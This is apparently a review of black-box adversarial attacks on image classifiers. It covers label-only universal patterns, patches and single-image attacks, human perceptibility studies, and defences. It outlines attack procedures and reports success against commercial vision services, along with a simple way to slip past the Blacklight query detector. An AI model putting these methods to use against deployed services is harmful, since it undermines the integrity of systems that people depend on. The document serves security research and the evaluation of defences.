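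The same limit produced a very different result in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which describes an attack on models that process both images and text. Participants labelled 50 pictures, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". They caught 27.4% of the altered pictures at a limit of 8 and 42% at a limit of 16. Differences in the pictures, instructions or patterns, among other things, could explain the gap between the studies. Redgrave and Czajka's participants also had an advantage, because the original of every altered photograph was among their 50 pictures.

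A second experiment in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* held more of these factors constant. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with an L∞ limit of 16, and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two, so the attacks clearly differed in visibility despite having the same limit. Because all 40 pictures were altered, these percentages compare the attacks with each other but don't measure how often people would notice them in normal use.

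*MAME* (2025) instead measured the size of the smallest change that each participant could detect. Changes that were equally hard to notice differed in size depending on the kind of image feature they affected. People tolerated larger changes to simple, local features. Several image measures, including SSIM, showed the same pattern.

### How well distance measures predict what people see

A distance measure could replace a human test of the blended digits if it predicted people's judgements well, but pixel distances do not seem good enough. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people chose among altered versions of the same picture. On average, their selections differed by less than one choice from one another, but by more than one from the selection based on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

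Learned distances looked more promising. LPIPS compares two images by their activations in a trained network instead of by their pixels. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that, across different attacks, average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how easily people noticed the attack. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS predicted people's judgements better than L2 did.

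In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) found much weaker correlations for single images. They collected ratings from 346 people on six attacks that recolour or redraw photographs without any limit on pixel changes. Each person rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They then compared each altered photograph's average rating with 15 measures of its similarity to the original, including SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR, which depends on the average squared pixel change. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the photographs in the same order as people did, and 0 no relation.

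| Attack | Success rate (any wrong label) | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Best rank correlation of any measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (shifts colours) | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| cAdv (recolours regions) | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Natural Color Fool (recolours regions) | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| DiffAttack (redraws with an image generator) | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
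| AdvPP (redraws with an image generator) | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| ACA (redraws with an image generator) | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

People noticed all six attacks. Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if its average rating was within 0.2 of the rating for real photographs, but the smallest gap was 1.1. The most successful attack had the lowest rating and the least successful had the highest, but the other four show no clear pattern.

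These attacks targeted a network trained to resist small changes, so they probably had to make larger ones. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) had already pointed out that visible flaws appear when an attack has to work reliably on robust networks.

Noisy ratings could partly explain the low correlations. For Natural Color Fool, each altered photograph had fewer than two ratings on average. But the AdvPP photographs had about ten ratings each, and their best correlation was lower than that of any other attack. The type of comparison probably explains more of the difference from the 2020 result. A measure can separate very visible attacks from subtle ones on average but still be poor at predicting which of two pictures from the same attack people will notice. The six attacks, which change colours and textures, also differ from those on which LPIPS did well in 2020.

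For bias maps, a distance can therefore rule out extreme claims but can't settle close comparisons. A change of 0.4 across a black background is clearly visible. It is much harder to tell whether people would notice a mean digit at a weight of 0.45 more than a bias map at 0.8, and the two methods change the picture so differently that even a good measure might rank them wrongly.

Some recent papers distinguish between measured image differences and what people notice. *RAID* (2025), which introduces a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. The paper avoids calling even the smallest changes imperceptible, because a distance measure can't establish that. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports lower learned distances after limiting the largest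 pixel changes, but does not treat them as direct evidence that people would notice the changes less.

Testing the blended digits on people would be fairly cheap. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one attack with 50 participants at about £215. Participants could see a set of pictures containing unaltered digits, bias-map blends at a weight of 0.8, mean-digit blends at 0.45 and plain grey blends at 0.8. For each picture, they would name the digit and say whether the picture looked altered.

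## Searching for one pattern that works on every image, 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups used labels to improve a single pattern step by step. They added a trial pattern to a set of real images, counted how many labels changed to see how well it worked, then adjusted the pattern and counted again. These attacks are the most similar to the bias map because the attacker also makes one pattern in advance. To make a bias map, however, the attacker uses the labels to average noise, which shows only what works near grey. The attacker can't tell whether the map works on real pictures until it is blended into them.

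### Building a pattern from stripes

Wu and colleagues called their method DUAttack. The attacker starts with an empty pattern and 500 real images. In each round, the attacker picks one colour channel and a one-pixel-wide diagonal stripe that wraps around at the edge, crossing every row and column once. The attacker then makes two versions of the pattern, one with the stripe slightly brighter and one with it slightly darker, and adds each to the images. If the brighter stripe changes 212 of the 500 labels and the darker one changes 205, the attacker keeps the brighter stripe. The attacker compares totals across many images because a single label would rarely reveal such a small difference.

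Randomly chosen stripes can undo one another, so the attacker keeps a running record of past changes and adds 0.9 times that record to each new step. This technique, called momentum, should make changes that repeatedly help grow faster. The printed pseudocode extends past changes only in the darker version and reverses them in the brighter one, so the released code may differ. The attacker also shrinks the pattern whenever its L2 norm exceeds a chosen limit.

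Wu and colleagues chose stripes because the early layers of image networks respond strongly to them. Stripes also make the search much smaller. These patterns have the same value along each wrapped diagonal, so a 224×224 colour pattern depends on 672 numbers instead of 150,528.

The usual settings were 1,000 rounds with 500 images and two versions per round, or about a million queries. Borji and Lin used the same number of queries to make their CIFAR-10 maps. Hogan and Kailkhura published a universal attack that relied only on labels two years before DUAttack, although Wu and colleagues describe DUAttack as the first.

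### How large the changes were

On ImageNet, a DUAttack pattern made for VGG16 caused the network to mislabel 77.36% of the test images it had originally labelled correctly. The L2 size of the change was 3,912, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Dividing by the square root of 150,528, the number of colour values in an image, gives about 10 levels per value, or 4% of the range. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used 10 levels as their L∞ limit, although an L2 limit allows some values to change by more.

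The original white-box attack, which uses gradients, fooled VGG16 on only 57.78% of images when given the same 500 images and a perturbation of similar size. It does better with more images. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists a rate of 78.3% for it on VGG16 and 97.4% for the paper's own gradient-based method, both with an L∞ limit of 10. DUAttack therefore roughly matched the original attack without access to gradients, but stayed well below the best white-box attack.

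The CIFAR-10 result looks even stronger, at 91.97%, but the size of the change is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues give an L2 distance of 13.23 without stating the pixel scale. If pixels ran from 0 to 255, the average change would be a quarter of one level, and saving the picture would mostly remove it. If they ran from 0 to 1, the average change would be 0.24, or 61 levels out of 255. The second scale is much more likely, because the same paper gives a distance of 15.33 for an attack that moves every colour value by a fixed step. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step would be 0.28, close to the commonly used 0.3.

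A change of 61 levels is easy to see, and the high fooling rate may partly reflect the size of the change, since a pattern that overwhelms the images reaches about 90% with ten classes. The two gradient-based universal attacks in the same test scored 89.94% and 88.69% at similar sizes, so all three results are close to 90%.

In *Decision-BADGE*, Yu, Jeon and Hwang (2023) reran DUAttack on CIFAR-10 with a smaller change than the earlier test and a stated scale. Each pixel value could change by at most 10 out of 255 (an L∞ limit). The attack changed 85% of labels on one convolutional network, 82% on another and 60% on a third. On two transformers, a newer type of network not built mainly from small filters, it changed 36% and 43%. Random patterns of about this size changed between 7% and 24%.

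| DUAttack pattern | Attacked network | Average change, in levels out of 255 | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, made for VGG16 | VGG16 | 10 | 77% |
| ImageNet, made for VGG16 | ResNet50 | 10 | 43% |
| ImageNet, made for VGG16 | ResNet50 | 3 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, made for VGG16 | VGG16 | 61 (probably) | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, made for VGG16 | ResNet50 | 61 (probably) | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, made for VGG16 | ResNet50 | 15 (probably) | 53% |
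| CIFAR-10, rerun by Yu and colleagues | ResNet18 | 10 | 85% |

### Labels or stripes?

Wu and colleagues emphasise that their patterns transfer well between networks. They made a pattern for each of five ImageNet networks and tested each pattern on all five. Every combination gave a fooling rate of at least 30%. They also applied a pattern made for VGG16 to 64 photographs, and an object detector then made mistakes on 35 of them.

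But the transfer results also raise doubts about how much the labels contribute. An attacker who queries a network should learn something about that network's particular weaknesses, so the pattern made for it should work best. For four of the five networks, the pattern made for VGG16 worked better:

| Attacked network | Pattern made for this network | Pattern made for VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 77.4% | 77.4% |
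| VGG19 | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| ResNet50 | 40.9% | 43.1% |
| ResNet101 | 32.8% | 38.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 34.6% | 36.7% |

Zhang and colleagues found that plain repeating patterns, such as horizontal stripes, vertical stripes or a checkerboard, fooled image networks without any queries or optimisation, which suggests that stripes of almost any kind may be enough to disturb these networks.

Wu and colleagues compared their stripes with two alternatives on MNIST. Changing random pixels gave a fooling rate of 45%, a general-purpose search method called CMA-ES gave 68%, and stripes with momentum gave 83%, all at similar sizes. This shows that the choice of search matters, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the stripes from that of the momentum. They also didn't test a random mixture of stripes made without labels, which would show how much the queries add.

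### Aiming at a chosen class

An attacker who wants a particular label needs stripes that do more than disturb the network. The pattern must contain features the network associates with the target class, and those features must outweigh the ones in the underlying image.

Even untargeted patterns can work this way. Zhang and colleagues used gradients to make one that led VGG16 to label 90.1% of all test photographs "brain coral". When they fed the network the pattern alone, its class scores closely matched its average scores for the altered photographs. The network was mainly responding to the pattern, even though the pattern was much fainter than the photographs. When they added random noise instead, the network labelled only 50 of 50,000 photographs "brain coral", which doesn't fit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' earlier suggestion that such dominant labels occupy large regions of the space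 of images.

Borji and Lin's network also recognised most of its bias maps on their own, but when a map was combined with a real digit, the digit usually determined the label. Searching on real images directly favours patterns that can influence the label despite the digit's strokes.

Wu and colleagues tested DUAttack on an MNIST classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial, which they ran as an online service. They compared it with SimBA, PGD, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' UAP. SimBA searches using the classifier's scores. For PGD and UAP, Wu and colleagues used the gradients of a separate network, then tried the results on the Azure classifier.

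| Attack | Pattern | Any wrong label (L2 distance) | Chosen label (L2 distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | New for each image | 67.4% (4.75) | 23.7% (5.43) |
| SimBA | New for each image | 83.5% (1.17) | 46.6% (1.69) |
| UAP | One for all images | 56.2% (7.11) | 31.7% (5.29) |
| DUAttack | One for all images | 83.1% (4.73) | 40.5% (4.71) |

SimBA did about as well as DUAttack while changing the images a quarter to a third as much, which gives an idea of how much more change a single pattern needs to work on every image.

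The targeted rate of 40.5% leaves out digits that already had the target label, so it is comparable with the corrected rates for bias maps. An L2 distance of 4.71 is an average change of 0.17 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A nearly grey bias map changes a digit by that much at a blending weight of about 0.34, according to the earlier rough estimate. At that weight, Borji and Lin's bias maps converted at most 0.1% of the other digits, and their mean digits converted about 3%. The Azure classifier may have been easier to fool, and Wu and colleagues don't say which digits they used as targets, but the gap is too large to attribute to these details with much confidence. At the settings Wu and colleagues give for Azure, one pattern takes about 500,000 queries, so ten targets would take about five million, half of what Borji and Lin used for their MNIST maps.

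### One pattern per class, from labels alone

Decision-BADGE, an attack by Yu and colleagues, comes closest to doing what bias maps were meant to do. In each round, the attacker randomly shifts every colour value in the pattern up or down by a small amount. The attacker tries this shift and its opposite on a batch of 256 images and compares how many images receive the target label with each. The attacker then moves the pattern in the better direction, by an amount that depends on the difference between the two counts.

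Each round has to test many images, because such a small shift rarely changes the label of any single image. In an untargeted attack by Yu and colleagues, the pattern fooled the network on 21% of test images when each round used one image, and on 83% when each round used 32 images, with the same number of rounds.

The targeted test used CIFAR-10, five networks and an L∞ limit of 10 out of 255. Averaged over the ten targets, between 70% and 89% of all images ended up in the target class, depending on the network. Excluding images that were already in that class, the range was roughly 67% to 88%.

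Success also varied widely across the 50 combinations of network and target, so an attacker who needs one specific label can't rely on the averages. In the best case, the network labelled 98% of images "ship". In four combinations, only about 10% of images got the target label, so the pattern had no useful effect. The failed targets were "deer" on two networks, "ship" on one and "dog" on another.

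Yu and colleagues used about 156,000 rounds for their main untargeted patterns. Each round ran two tests on 256 images, which adds up to about 80 million queries. They left reducing this number to future work. With this many queries, seeing the scores hardly helped. In an untargeted comparison, the best version with scores fooled the network on 88.2% of images, and the best version with only labels fooled it on 87.2%. Hiding the scores would therefore give a service almost no protection from this attack if it allowed unlimited queries.

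Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, searched for universal patterns using the classifier's logits, so their attack is not label-only. For a targeted attack, they measured how far the target class's logit was above the correct class's logit, or above the highest other logit if they didn't know the correct class. They aimed to avoid detection by sending each image only once or twice, since a defender might notice thousands of slightly different copies of the same picture.

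The results from Willmott and colleagues still suggest how difficult the targeted problem is. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 16 out of 255, an average of 28% of images reached the target with one query per image and 52% with two. On ImageNet, they tried three target classes with two queries per image, and 44% to 52% of photographs reached the target after four million queries per class. With one query per image, they tried a single target class, and 21% of photographs reached it after 40 million queries. The abstract gives a rate of 66% for ImageNet with two queries, but that figure is not in the results table. They acknowledge that these numbers of queries are impractical, and an attacker who sees only labels would have less information.

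### A small patch instead of a faint pattern

Tao, An and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, took a different approach to visibility. Their attack, HardBeat, replaces a small square of the picture and leaves everything else alone. The attacker looks for a mask m and a pattern p for which

f((1 − m)x + mp) = t

holds for as many images x as possible, where t is the target class. The mask is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. This is the blending formula used for bias maps, except that the weight is 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else.

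HardBeat makes each patch for one pair of classes, for example to get cats labeled as dogs. It is less universal than DUAttack, since a patch made for cats may not work on trucks. The attacker has 100 images of the source class and can make 50,000 queries. The standard patch covers 7×7 pixels of a 32×32 image, just under 5% of its area.

The attacker starts with random positions and random, mostly black-or-white colour values. After 70% of the position tests, they concentrate on positions near the best one so far. The attacker then fixes the position and improves only the pattern.

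To decide how to change it, the attacker adds several small random noises to the patch and checks which noisy versions give the target label on each image. Suppose a share q of them succeed. Let n̄⁺ be the average noise in the successful versions and n̄⁻ the average noise in the others. Tao and colleagues' estimate for that image then works out to

2q(1 − q)(n̄⁺ − n̄⁻)

Apart from the factor in front, this is the simpler classification-image formula from vision research. HardBeat therefore still uses the averaging behind bias maps, but the attacker repeats it at every step, around the current patch and on real images. If the noisy versions all succeed or all fail, the attacker has no second group for comparison and uses the average noise with a plus or minus sign.

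The attacker then pools the estimates from all the images. A plain average works poorly because the estimates often point in conflicting directions. HardBeat gives more weight to images on which the noisy patches have become more successful since the last step, and less to images on which they already succeed every time. For patches meant to make the classifier label cats as dogs, this weighting raised the success rate from 20.9% to 80.1%.

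In HardBeat, the attacker also keeps every past patch with its success rate and often returns to one of the best four. About half the time, the attacker blends that patch with another successful patch that looks similar, hoping to find a better one between them. Removing the blending cut the number of class pairs with a success rate above 50% from 25 to 14 on one CIFAR-10 network. Removing the special weighting of images cut it to 9.

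On that network, larger patches worked on more of the 90 possible class pairs:

| Patch | Share of the image | Pairs above 90% success | Pairs above 50% | Pairs above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.9% | 0 | 5 | 23 |
| 5×5 | 2.4% | 3 | 13 | 36 |
| 7×7 | 4.8% | 7 | 25 | 60 |

Tao and colleagues also adapted several earlier attacks to make 7×7 patches. HopSkipJump, the best of the label-only attacks on single images, had no class pairs above 90% success and seven above 50%. Sparse-RS, which normally uses confidence scores but here had only labels, did slightly better, with three pairs above 90% and nine above 50%. HardBeat was clearly stronger but still failed on many pairs. Across eight networks that recognise objects, house numbers or German road signs, it exceeded 90% success on 3% to 13% of class pairs and 50% on 16% to 39%, depending on the network. Tao and colleagues report that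 even white-box patches had limited success on the hardest pairs, so the lack of scores can't be the only reason HardBeat failed.

The results on commercial services look surprisingly good compared with those on Tao and colleagues' own networks. They trained house-number classifiers on Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, then attacked them with only ten images and 240 queries per patch. Over ten pairs of digits on each service, HardBeat averaged 74% success on both, while HopSkipJump averaged 60% on Azure and 53% on Clarifai. On their own house-number networks, with 50,000 queries, at most 14 of the 90 pairs exceeded 70% at the same threshold on one network and 20 on the other. The services' classifiers may have been easier to fool, or the ten pairs, whose selection the paper doesn't explain, may have been unusually easy.

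### Tests against defences

Both DUAttack and HardBeat did well against the defences their designers tried, but several of the tests were easy for the attacker.

Wu and colleagues tried three defences that clean up the image: smoothing, JPEG compression and a method that removes small variations in brightness and colour. They also trained networks on images containing the universal pattern. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the defended networks fell to about 50% when the pattern had an L2 size of 8 and close to 20% when it had a size of 16. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, as seems likely, these sizes correspond to average changes of about 37 and 74 levels out of 255. The defences may well be more useful against a pattern that changes each value by 10 levels.

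Tao and colleagues tested three defences of other kinds. One of them, PatchCleanser, covers different parts of the picture with black masks and accepts a label if it stays the same wherever the masks are. It guaranteed a correct answer for only 0.17% of the patched CIFAR-10 images and none of the house numbers. This is partly because the images are so small. A mask large enough to hide a 7×7 patch also hides much of a 32×32 picture, so the network makes mistakes even on clean images. The result may not hold for a patch that covers the same share of a larger photograph.

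Blacklight instead looks for suspicious queries by comparing small segments of each new image with those of earlier ones, because most label-only attacks send many nearly identical images. When Tao and colleagues added random noise to their images before each query, Blacklight flagged only 0.2% of queries, and HardBeat still averaged 70% success on Clarifai. This is more worrying for defenders, since the attacker avoided detection with a trivial change and little loss of success.

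The third defence, SentiNet, cuts out the part of a picture that seems to determine its label and pastes it onto other pictures. If they all get the same label, the part is probably an adversarial patch. SentiNet's designers had reported a detection rate of 98.5% for white-box patches, but its accuracy on HardBeat patches was 50.5%. Tao and colleagues think label-only patches are harder to recognise this way because they have a weaker connection to the target class.

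### A little change everywhere or a lot in one place

A whole-image pattern can change a picture more than a small patch does, so the two types don't divide neatly into invisible and visible. A 7×7 colour patch covers 147 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, it can change a picture by an L2 distance of at most √147, or 12.1, and black and white values on a mid-grey background would change it by about 6.1. Yu and colleagues' whole-image patterns, limited to 10 levels per value, change it by at most 2.2, but DUAttack's original CIFAR-10 pattern changes it by 13.2, more than any 7×7 patch could.

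The two methods differ much more in L∞ distance, because a patch can turn a black pixel white, while Yu and colleagues' patterns change no value by more than 4% of the range. The main difference for a viewer, which neither measure captures, is that a patch adds an obvious coloured square and a faint pattern does not. The patch leaves 95% of the picture untouched, so the subject is usually still obvious. The faint pattern may look like grain or stripes. In Redgrave and Czajka's experiment, people noticed most changes even at a limit of 8 levels, so a limit of 10 does not guarantee that a pattern will go unnoticed. The papers on DUAttack, Decision-BADGE and HardBeat report no tests with human viewers.

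An attacker could in principle put a patch on a real object as a sticker, which people may ignore even if they see it. A whole-image pattern better suits an attacker who can edit the digital file and wants the edit to go unnoticed.

The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the two methods used such different numbers of queries. Yu and colleagues used about 80 million for a pattern, and HardBeat used 50,000 for a patch. An attacker using HardBeat would need nine patches, 900 images and 450,000 queries to make the classifier label all nine other CIFAR-10 classes as frogs, and would have to know which patch to use on each picture. Those 450,000 queries are still less than 1% of Yu and colleagues' total. A fair test would give both methods the same number of queries and have people look at the results.

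### Where the work went after 2023

Researchers continued to improve universal patterns, but mostly without label queries. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) studies white-box patterns that transfer to other networks. In one of its comparisons, patterns from a method called M-SGA, made using AlexNet and VGG16, had untargeted fooling rates of 86% and 91% on those two networks, but only 38% to 78% on four others.

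*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) is closer to the original purpose of bias maps, because the attacker chooses the target. The attacker describes the target class and the other classes in words, then uses CLIP, a public model that relates images to text, to make a universal pattern for that target. This requires public pictures but no access to the attacked classifier or its training data. CLIP already connects the word "frog" to pictures of frogs, whereas Borji and Lin's attacker had to extract a rough idea of "frog" from a million labelled noise images.

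Recent targeted attacks that rely on label queries seem to focus on one image at a time. Yuan and colleagues and *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) both describe such attacks, and both assume the attacker already has at least one real picture that the classifier assigns to the target class.

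## Label-only attacks on single images and the defences, 2020 to 2026

An attacker makes a bias map by averaging noise around plain grey, far from any real picture. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) moved the averaging to the decision boundary, close to the picture the attacker wants to alter. The attack, presented at a security conference in 2020, became a standard comparison for later label-only attacks. It makes much smaller changes than a bias map, but the attacker has to start again for every picture.

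### Averaging at the decision boundary

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label our handwritten 3 as "8". The attacker starts with a real picture of an 8 and uses a binary search to find where the label changes on the way from the 8 to the 3. At that point, the attacker makes about 100 copies of the picture, adds a different tiny random change u to each, and calculates

(1/B) × (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B)

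where B is the number of copies and φ is +1 for a copy labelled "8" and −1 for any other. The sum points roughly in the direction that most favours "8" over its closest rival. The attacker takes a step that way, halves the step if the label "8" is lost, and then moves back towards the 3 until the boundary is reached again. Each round brings the picture closer to the original 3.

The binary search always stops slightly on the "8" side, so the answers are rarely split evenly. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average answer from each φ. Apart from a factor close to one, this gives the simpler classification-image formula multiplied by 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of the copies labelled "8". HardBeat later used this product to improve its patches.

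The linear observer from the earlier example shows why the new location matters. Its digit lay 5σ from the boundary. For noise that ranges evenly from black to white, σ is about 0.29, so the shortest change that crosses the boundary has an L2 length of about 1.4. Blending in the bias map required a weight of 0.86, which changes the digit by an L2 distance of about 12. Nearly all of that change fades the digit towards grey without moving it closer to the boundary. HopSkipJump searches for the shortest change, but that change depends on the strokes in the picture, so another picture of a 3 needs its own search.

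A hundred copies give only a rough estimate of the gradient's direction. By the rule for linear observers, the estimate's correlation with the true gradient would be about 0.27 on MNIST, 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. The attack still works because the attacker makes many such estimates, each from a better starting point, but larger images need more queries.

The attack also assumes the classifier accepts very precise inputs. With the published settings, when a picture is at a distance of 3 from the original digit, the attack randomly changes each pixel by about 0.00014, around a thirtieth of one grey level. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round away most of these changes.

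### How small the changes are

Chen and colleagues measured the median L2 distance after a fixed number of queries, using 1,000 correctly classified pictures from each of the smaller collections and 100 from ImageNet. For targeted attacks, they picked a random wrong class and started from a real picture of it. For untargeted attacks, they started by mixing noise into the original until its label changed. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of values in the picture makes the collections comparable:

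| Pictures | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Any wrong label | 22 | 15 | 13 |
| MNIST | Chosen label | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Any wrong label | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Chosen label | 12 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | Any wrong label | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet | Chosen label | 47 | 25 | 7.2 |

*Typical change per value, in levels out of 255. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks are ResNets.*

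The attacker's goal matters most on ImageNet, where forcing a chosen label takes about 13 times as much change to the image as causing any wrong label, after 20,000 queries. To force a chosen label, the attacker must avoid the rest of the thousand classes and starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class, which may be a poor starting point.

Averaging the answers, as HopSkipJump does, mainly saves queries. The Boundary Attack, which walks along the boundary at random, eventually gets similar results on MNIST. For a chosen label, its median L2 distance was 5.38 after 5,000 queries, against 2.24 for HopSkipJump, but after 20,000 queries the distances were 1.98 and 1.96.

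### Ray search

Many researchers limit the L∞ distance instead of the L2 distance. Under such a limit, the strongest changes tend to move every value up or down by the full amount allowed. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, therefore search only for which values to raise and which to lower. The attacker first brightens the whole picture until the label changes, and notes the distance. The attacker then reverses the direction of a block of values and tests the picture at the same distance. If the original label comes back, the reversal hasn't helped, and the attacker drops it after a single query. If the label is still wrong, a binary search finds the new, shorter distance. The first block is the whole picture, and later blocks are halves, quarters and so on.

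RayS needs no gradient estimate or choice of step size. In an untargeted test with at most 10,000 queries per image, it fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.8% of ImageNet photographs at an L∞ limit of 0.05, using 574 queries on average. HopSkipJump fooled the same model on 19.9% at that limit. On CIFAR-10, at a limit of 0.031, both attacks succeeded on nearly every image, but RayS used about a fifth fewer queries.

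RayS succeeded on all the MNIST digits with an average of 107 queries when each pixel could change by up to 0.3. A nearly grey bias map at a blending weight of 0.6 also changes each pixel by about 0.3, but it converts only 0.6% of digits to the chosen label. RayS has the easier goal because it accepts any wrong label, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Recent untargeted attacks

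By 2026, researchers were working both to shrink the image changes that label-only attacks make with thousands of queries and to keep the changes modest, though visible, with a few dozen.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARS-OPT. It builds on the method of Cheng and colleagues, in which the attacker looks for the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary. In ARS-OPT, the attacker also keeps a second direction that accumulates past improvements, mixes it with the current one, and estimates the gradient at the mixture, which amounts to looking slightly ahead before each step. If the distance changed smoothly and had a single valley, an idealised version of the attack would be guaranteed an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T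 for Sign-OPT, an earlier attack. Real decision boundaries don't meet these conditions, so the experiments are better evidence.

A second version, PARS-OPT, also tests directions suggested by the gradients of other networks that the attacker owns. It is therefore not a purely label-only attack. Xu and colleagues tested both on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. I have converted their average L2 distances to levels out of 255 below:

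| Attack | Inception-v4, any wrong label | Inception-v4, chosen label | Swin, any wrong label | Swin, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 5.7 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Sign-OPT | 4.3 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.1 |
| QEBA | 1.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| ARS-OPT | 4.6 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller search space | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| PARS-OPT with two other networks | 1.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

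*After 10,000 queries for any wrong label and 20,000 for a chosen label.*

Looking ahead clearly helps on Swin, but on Inception-v4 the basic ARS-OPT does slightly worse than Sign-OPT when any wrong label counts. Shrinking the search space makes a larger difference. The attacker draws random changes at 56×56 pixels and enlarges them, which leaves 9,408 numbers to explore instead of 150,528 or more. QEBA, an older variant of HopSkipJump, also searches a smaller space, and it narrowly beats the reduced-space version of ARS-OPT in one of the four columns. Gradients from the other networks help most when any wrong label counts.

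These averages look worse than Chen and colleagues' medians partly because a few difficult photographs can raise an average a lot. The targets may have been fairly easy, because Xu and colleagues always chose the next class in ImageNet's list, and neighbouring classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* takes the second direction. Its attack, DPAttack, builds a good first pattern without any queries. The attacker splits the picture into small blocks, measures their mix of fine and coarse detail, and generates random noise with the same mix. Networks tend to be most sensitive to the coarser detail, which also varies most in ordinary photographs. On a ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary along such a pattern was 0.07 under L∞, against 0.53 for RayS's uniform brightening. The attacker then refines the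 pattern much as in RayS, but reverses whole runs of values that already move the same way, to keep the pattern intact.

In a test on 200 ImageNet photographs with an L∞ limit of 0.05, DPAttack fooled the ResNet-50 on 55% of them within 50 queries, 66% within 100 and 97.5% within 1,000. RayS reached 16.5%, 25% and 89.5% at the same query limits. DPAttack needed more queries against a large CLIP model, which it fooled on 50% of pictures within 100 queries and 78.5% within 1,000. It also changed the top label on four commercial services, with success rates of 100% on Google's and Imagga's, 90% on Baidu's and 75% on Tencent's. Successful attacks took about 20 queries on average.

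All these rates count any wrong label, but commercial services use so many labels that a changed one can still describe the image reasonably well. The changes are also larger than those of ARS-OPT. A limit of 0.05 is almost 13 levels out of 255, and attacks of this type change nearly every pixel value by the full amount. In Redgrave and Czajka's experiment, people noticed most changes even at 8 levels. An attacker can therefore use thousands fewer queries by making changes that people are more likely to see.

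### Recent targeted attacks

An attacker who wants a particular label must first find a direction that leads to it, then refine that direction. RayS often fails at the first step because brightening a picture and reversing blocks may never produce the target label. Yuan and colleagues' GuidedRay starts from a real picture of the target class. The attacker makes many variants of this picture by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours. For each variant, the attacker moves every value of the image under attack by the same amount towards the variant and checks the label once. Once a variant yields the target label, the attacker uses RayS's search to shorten the distance.

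Yuan and colleagues tested both goals with 1,000 pictures from each collection, but allowed much larger changes for chosen labels:

| Pictures | Any wrong label: L∞ limit | Success | Chosen label: L∞ limit | Success, one target picture | Success, ten target pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 57% | 0.03 | 81% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 76% | 0.03 | 30% | 43% |
| ImageNet | 0.03 | 94% | 0.2 | 40% | 71% |

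*Within 5,000 queries per picture.*

On ImageNet, the targeted attack succeeded less than half as often with one target picture, even though the limit was almost seven times as large. A limit of 0.2 is 51 levels out of 255, which is plainly visible. With only 1,000 queries and one target picture, the targeted attack succeeded 31% of the time on CIFAR-10, 5% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on ImageNet.

GuidedRay still did better than the five earlier attacks in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump reached 52% within 5,000 queries and RayS 39%. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump reached 36% and RayS never succeeded. Most of GuidedRay's failures on ImageNet seem to come from the first stage. Even with 10,000 queries, it found a direction that led to the target for only 42% of photographs when given one target picture, and for 75% when given ten. Good information about the target class therefore helps more than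 a better way of refining the change, but Borji and Lin's ImageNet maps were too poor to provide it.

### A million queries once or a thousand per image

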